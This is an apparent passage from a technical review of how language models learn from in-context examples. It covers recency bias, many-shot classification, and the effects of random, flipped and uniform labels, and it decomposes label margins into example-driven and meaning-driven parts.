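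Gemma-2 2B reduces recency in another way. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* found that the heads that supply its function vectors also favour later examples. When the examples could attend to one another, the centre of these heads' attention moved about half a position earlier in ten-example prompts, but often did not move in three-example prompts. This correction happens before the heads copy anything, through changes in the examples' representations. When some examples were ambiguous about the task, the same exchange of information moved attention towards the clear ones instead.

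### Prompts with many examples

By the formula, classification should still work with very long prompts. Suppose a task has 77 equally common classes and a head has L = 3. If we ignore the sink and other text, the matching mass is 0.21 whether the prompt has 770 examples or 7,700. Each wrong class gets 0.01, so the right label receives far more attention than any other.

A short prompt may instead contain no matching example. With 77 classes, ten random examples include one of the right class only 12% of the time, and a hundred include one 73% of the time. With two classes, ten examples almost always include one. This fits the results of *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, in which accuracy levelled off at around 16 to 32 examples on two-class tasks but was still rising at 128 on tasks with more classes.

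*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same pattern in older models. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 percentage points on five classification datasets. On Banking-77, a set of customer questions with 77 labels, choosing examples that shared words with the query, instead of random ones, improved accuracy by 51.5 points when the prompt had one example. The gain was only 4.9 points with 1,500 examples, since a large random sample usually contains good matches.

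Order also mattered less in these long prompts. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten. But grouping the examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that examples need neighbours with different labels to form good representations. Recency could also contribute, because grouping fills the most favoured positions, those nearest the query, with a single label.

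They proposed that long prompts help mainly by giving attention more examples to select from. In support, they found that accuracy barely changed when each example could attend only to nearby examples but the query could attend to every example.

Selecting similar examples works less well for problems that require reasoning. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested prompts with up to 128 examples, including worked solutions in mathematics and questions about detective stories. The most similar examples beat the least similar ones on Banking-77, a classification task, but did worse than them on the reasoning tasks, probably because two questions can sound alike and need different methods. The order of the examples mattered more as worked solutions were added, while its effect on classification stayed small. Adding solutions could still improve accuracy, as when Qwen3-14B's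 score on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128. A vote weighted by the similarity of the questions explains the classification results much better than the reasoning results.

Distance may also weaken matching by meaning. Oskin hid a seven-digit code and three similar decoys in a long document, then asked for the code either by an exact word or by a description that shared no content words with the passage. When the code was about 1,000 tokens back, Mistral-7B answered 95% of the description questions correctly. At 32,000 tokens, it answered 6 of 81 description questions and 72 of 81 exact-word questions correctly. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B answered 0 of 82 description questions and 77 of 82 exact-word questions correctly.

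A thousand Banking-77 examples take up about 27,000 tokens, so the earliest ones are nearly as far from the query as the hidden code in Mistral's test. Matching a complaint about a hotel to one about a train is more like the description test than the exact-word test. Labelling is easier in that any nearby example of the right class is enough, but the most distant examples in a long prompt may contribute less than their number suggests.

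## Whether the labels shown in the prompt decide the answer

Some language models clearly do not respond to wrong example labels as the aggregation account predicts. In that account, the answer is a vote over the labels, so in a two-class task, random labels should reduce accuracy to chance, and if every label is wrong, the answer should usually be wrong too.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on classification and multiple-choice questions from 26 datasets. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the labels with random choices from the task's possible answers. Scores fell by no more than about 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

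Other changes to the examples reduced performance more. Using random English words as labels reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way, and replacing the example inputs with unrelated text reduced it by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly convey the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, while the model has already learned in training which label belongs to which input. This is a version of the task-identification account.

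The averages make labels look less important than they are. Half of the set-ups used a "channel" method, in which the model predicts the input from each possible label and chooses the label that makes the input most probable. Among the set-ups that predicted labels directly, several did little better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. Some individual drops were also much larger than the average. With random labels, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset.

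*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the test on 17 classification datasets, using direct prediction and plain accuracy. On average, accuracy fell by 0.31 points for every percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 31 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. On a hate-speech dataset, the difference for GPT-J reached 80 points. Labels mattered least on tasks the models could barely do.

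### What accuracy hides

Accuracy depends only on which label is most probable. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the answer is still right, but the log-probability drops by 0.46 nats. Kossen and colleagues therefore measured the log-probability of the correct label, using LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models with as many examples as fitted in the prompt.

Randomly labelled examples lowered the log-probability of the correct answer in almost every case where the model beat guessing with correctly labelled ones. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average drop was 0.51 nats on film reviews, equivalent to dividing the correct answer's probability by 1.7, and 0.80 nats on news topics. On the film reviews, only one of the four Falcon models lost much accuracy, although the log-probabilities fell for all four. Kossen and colleagues also found that random labels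 did more harm as prompts got longer, so a test with 16 examples would understate this effect.

The researchers then built a task whose answers no model could have learned in training. Two of them took private messages they had sent each other and asked the models to identify the writer. All the models except one small instruction-tuned Falcon did better than chance. A model may have learned in training that people write in different styles, but it could learn which style belonged to which researcher only from the labels in the prompt.

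### Flipped labels

Random labels follow no consistent rule, so ignoring them may be reasonable. Flipped labels are a harder test because they do follow a rule. In sentiment classification, for example, every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", so the examples and the ordinary meanings of the labels support opposite answers.

Wei and colleagues flipped the example labels in prompts with 16 examples per class, using six two-class datasets. They scored answers against the normal labels, so a model that fully followed the flipped labels would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Small models changed little and often stayed above 50%. The GPT-3 models, even the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a word's meaning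 emerges as models get larger.

OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 differently from GPT-3 and had not published its size, so comparing these models does not isolate the effect of size. The comparison within Google's PaLM family is cleaner. PaLM's accuracy with flipped labels went as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. Instruction tuning trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, usually with meaningful labels. It also raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar", so it helped the model use examples when word meaning did not interfere.

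Kossen and colleagues disagree that small models ignore flipped labels. The models they tested, some with only 7 billion parameters, learned to predict flipped labels better than chance. Their models were newer and their prompts often longer, which may explain some of the difference in results. But the models remained less certain with flipped labels than with normal ones, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. When the labels were the arbitrary letters A and B, the models learned either assignment of letters to classes equally easily.

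A badly chosen measure can also make a small model's partial response to flipped labels look like a complete failure. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are more useful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on film reviews with eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, so with flipped examples it gave the flipped label slightly more than half the time.

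*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also found that small models, including Mamba models, which have no attention, could learn flipped labels on some tasks. Following flipped labels is therefore evidence that a model uses the labels, but not that it uses them through attention.

### Splitting the margin in two

Gao and Gao measured how strongly a model follows the examples and how strongly it follows word meaning. They used four distinctions with obvious names, such as "animal" versus "food", and put twelve examples in each prompt. They wrote each prompt once with the natural labels and once with them swapped. In both versions, the correct answer is the one the examples support.

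With natural labels, the examples and the words' meaning favour the same answer. With exchanged labels, they oppose each other. If R is the part of the margin that follows the examples and P is the part that follows word meaning, then

natural margin = R + P

exchanged margin = R − P

so R is half the sum of the two margins and P is half their difference. Qwen3-4B had margins of 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives

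R = (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.9

P = (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.5

The two parts are nearly equal, so exchanging the labels almost cancels the margin, as it also did in SmolLM3 and Llama-3.2-3B. Flipped examples contribute nearly 3 nats in these models, but someone looking only at accuracy could conclude that the models barely learn from them.

The arithmetic gives an R and a P for any two margins, whether or not the model computes them separately. Suppose exchanged labels make a model rely less on word meaning, so that meaning contributes 3 nats in the natural prompt and 2 in the exchanged one, while the examples contribute 2.5 in both. The margins are then 5.5 and 0.5, and the calculation gives R = 3 instead of 2.5. P may also depend on the examples, because they show the model that the task is to name a topic.

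With that caution, the split offers a simple explanation of the results with random labels. Let c be the fraction of examples with the natural label, and suppose the examples' contribution is proportional to the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones. The margin in favour of the natural label is then

P + (2c − 1)R

For Qwen3-4B, this gives:

| Labels in the prompt | Margin for the natural label | Its probability if only the two labels are possible |
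|---|---|---|
| All natural | 5.40 | 0.996 |
| Half natural, half exchanged | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| All exchanged | −0.35 | 0.41 |

In a prompt with twelve random labels, chance differences in c would typically move the margin by about 0.8 nats, which is rarely enough to reverse a margin of 2.5. Random labels would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, even in a model that counts every label. With "foo" and "bar" as the labels, P is zero, so a model given random labels could only guess. Gao and Gao did not test the assumption of proportionality, but it shows why a small loss of accuracy can't rule out that the model counts labels.

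### How the balance changes with size

Gao and Gao repeated the measurement in four Qwen3 base models. They also removed upper-layer heads one at a time to find those that reduce the influence of word meaning. Removing such a head raises P.

| Parameters | Natural margin | Exchanged margin | R | P | Heads that hold P down | Sum of their effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 23 | 1.73 |
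| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 24 | 2.06 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 54 | 3.61 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 74 | 4.03 |

Word meaning had more influence in larger models, but the influence of the examples grew faster. Between the smallest model and the largest, P grew 2.6-fold and R grew 3.6-fold, so the exchanged margin rose from about zero to 1.05 nats. At 8 billion parameters, the label that the examples supported was nearly three times as probable as the other label.

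This changes how we should interpret Wei and colleagues' finding. The smallest model already has reader heads and heads that oppose word meaning, so a larger model can follow flipped labels without any new mechanism, as long as R exceeds P. Because accuracy depends on the sign of the margin, a gradual change in R and P can look like a sudden new ability. But the evidence covers one model family with up to 8 billion parameters, whereas PaLM's largest model had 540 billion.

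Gao and Gao attribute part of the trend to the heads that suppress meaning, because the summed effect of these heads rises with the exchanged margin. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tested 640 heads in each of the larger models but only 288 in each of the two smaller ones, which gave them more chances to find such heads in the larger models. The effects of removing heads one at a time also may not add up when the heads work together. The summed effect was 1.6 times P in the smallest model and 1.4 times P in the largest, so these heads did not become more effective relative to the influence they oppose. The faster growth of R explains the trend more directly.

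The source of P is less clear than its size. When Gao and Gao removed all MLPs except a named late group, the margin fell by 3.8 nats with natural labels, far more than with invented ones. They take this as evidence that word meaning affects the answer from outside the label-lookup circuit. But 3.8 nats is more than P, so the removal must also have reduced R, unless it reversed the effect of meaning.

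More heads also contribute to the lookup when the labels are meaningful. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that Gao and Gao had found with invented labels retained only about a quarter of R, while the larger set of 189 heads retained nearly all of it. Some of the added heads put 0.4 to 0.7 of their attention on the correct labels. When the labels were invented, these heads attended in much the same way but hardly affected the answer, presumably because they can move a word such as "animal" towards the output more easily than an arbitrary token.

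### Instruction tuning

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B had an R of 7.30 and a P of 6.75, both more than 2.5 times the base model's values. Its margins were therefore about 14 nats with natural labels and 0.55 with exchanged ones. Tuning made the model far more confident when examples and meaning agreed, but hardly changed the balance between them when they conflicted. Wei and colleagues also found that instruction tuning strengthens both influences, though in PaLM it strengthened the influence of meaning more.

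The lookup heads still worked after tuning. With only the base model's 189 lookup heads active at the final arrow, the tuned model kept 79% of R, while a random set of the same size kept almost none. On invented labels, these heads alone did at least as well as the whole model.

Heads outside this set, in layers 16 to 27, suppress the influence of word meaning in the tuned model. Removing them together raised P by 4.9 nats and lowered R by only 0.3. In the base model, a similar removal raised P by about 2 nats. Gao and Gao conclude that instruction tuning added suppression, which is true in absolute terms. But P was also larger in the tuned model, and the removal raised it by roughly three quarters in both models, so the suppression seems to have grown in proportion to the influence of word meaning.

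### One wrong example among eight

Examples can also conflict with each other. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) changed the rule in one example and left the rest correct. In one task, the model had to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used. In the other, it had to learn the meanings of invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". Models could not do either task without examples.

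A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 across four Qwen3 and Llama models. Accuracy still fell when the prompt had eight examples and the other seven were correct. When the wrong example turned a correct arithmetic answer into an incorrect one, Qwen3-4B had used that example's operation 81% of the time.

If all eight examples were weighted equally, the wrong rule would get only one eighth of the weight. To outweigh the other seven combined, the wrong example would need more than seven times the weight of each, or a score advantage of about 1.95. Recency alone probably can't account for this, since it gave the last label only about a twofold advantage in Gao and Gao's sentence prompts. The wrong example's position did matter, but something else must have amplified its effect.

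Jiao and colleagues looked for the cause in two groups of heads. The first group, in the early and middle layers, attends heavily to certain positions, and its output changes when the example there is wrong. Heads in the second group, in the late layers, reduce their support for the correct rule. Removing eight heads from the first group improved Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by a relative 11%, and removing five from the second improved Qwen3-0.6B's by 10%. In Qwen3-4B, no removal improved accuracy by more than 2%. The heads evidently contribute to the problem, but they explain only a small part of it in most of the models.

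### When every example has the same label

Identical labels concentrate the vote on one answer instead of spreading it as random labels do. In "In-Context Fixation", Liu gave six base models eight descriptions of animals, such as "barks, fetches sticks", all labelled "cat", and then asked about a dog. Accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B still got 42% right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, but none with eight "cat" labels. One correct example just before the query could raise accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

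All three accounts can explain the collapse. If every label is "cat", any weighted average of the labels is "cat", whatever the attention weights are. A predictor fitted to the examples would output "cat" for every query, and inferring the task from the examples could reasonably yield one in which the answer never changes.

Liu also labelled the examples with a mixture of five meaningless words. The models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers. But in a related test with four animals, the models gave the right word a probability of at most 0.2% even without examples, when nothing in the prompt indicated that the answer should be a one-word animal name. So "dog" may already have been unlikely without the nonsense labels, rather than suppressed by them.

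The four-animal test gives clearer evidence that the labels in the prompt are not a complete list of possible answers. When the examples used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Llama-3.2-1B gave "dog" a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.56 when "dog" was among the labels. The probability was 0.41 instead of 0.82 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.04 instead of 0.33 for Pythia-1B. Leaving a label out makes it less likely, but two of the models could still supply the missing member of an obvious category.

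Liu argues that the models first compute the right answer and then override it. In Llama-3.2-1B, converting the residual stream into logits partway through the network gave "dog" a higher score than "cat" nearly 100% of the time, even when every example was labeled "cat". This preference disappeared in the upper layers. But every query in this measure was about a dog, so a middle layer that always preferred "dog" would get the same score. Accuracy also fell to 49% by the final layer when the example labels were balanced. A test with equal numbers of cat and dog queries would show whether the middle layers distinguish cat queries from dog queries.

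### What the accounts borrow from each other

The aggregation account explains R. To explain why random labels often do little harm, it must also include a second source of evidence from the task-identification account, the model's prior knowledge of the label words. That knowledge can then count as a fixed contribution to the vote, as in the formula with P and R.

The task-identification account explains P, and how a model can answer "dog" when no example has that label. But the private-message task and invented labels both require pairings that the model can't have learned before. To explain these cases, the account has to assume that the model can build a new task from the pairs in the prompt, which is close to what the aggregation account describes. Flipped labels are an intermediate case, since a model could have learned "give the opposite label" in training. But that would not explain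 why its confidence stops rising while the evidence for the flipped task keeps growing. Its confidence may level off because an attention head passes on something closer to an average of the labels than to a running total.

The gradient-descent account can include prior knowledge by starting from a predictor that already reflects what the label words mean. Flipped examples then produce large errors and push the predictor towards the flipped labels. Learning from errors could also explain why one wrong example among eight has so much influence, because a rule fitted to the other seven predicts it worst. Online gradient descent would also fit Kossen and colleagues' finding that when they switched between normal and flipped labels halfway through a prompt, the models favoured whichever rule came last, even after seeing equal numbers of examples of each. But a vote with a recency bias would also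 produce this result, and none of these experiments shows a model computing an error.
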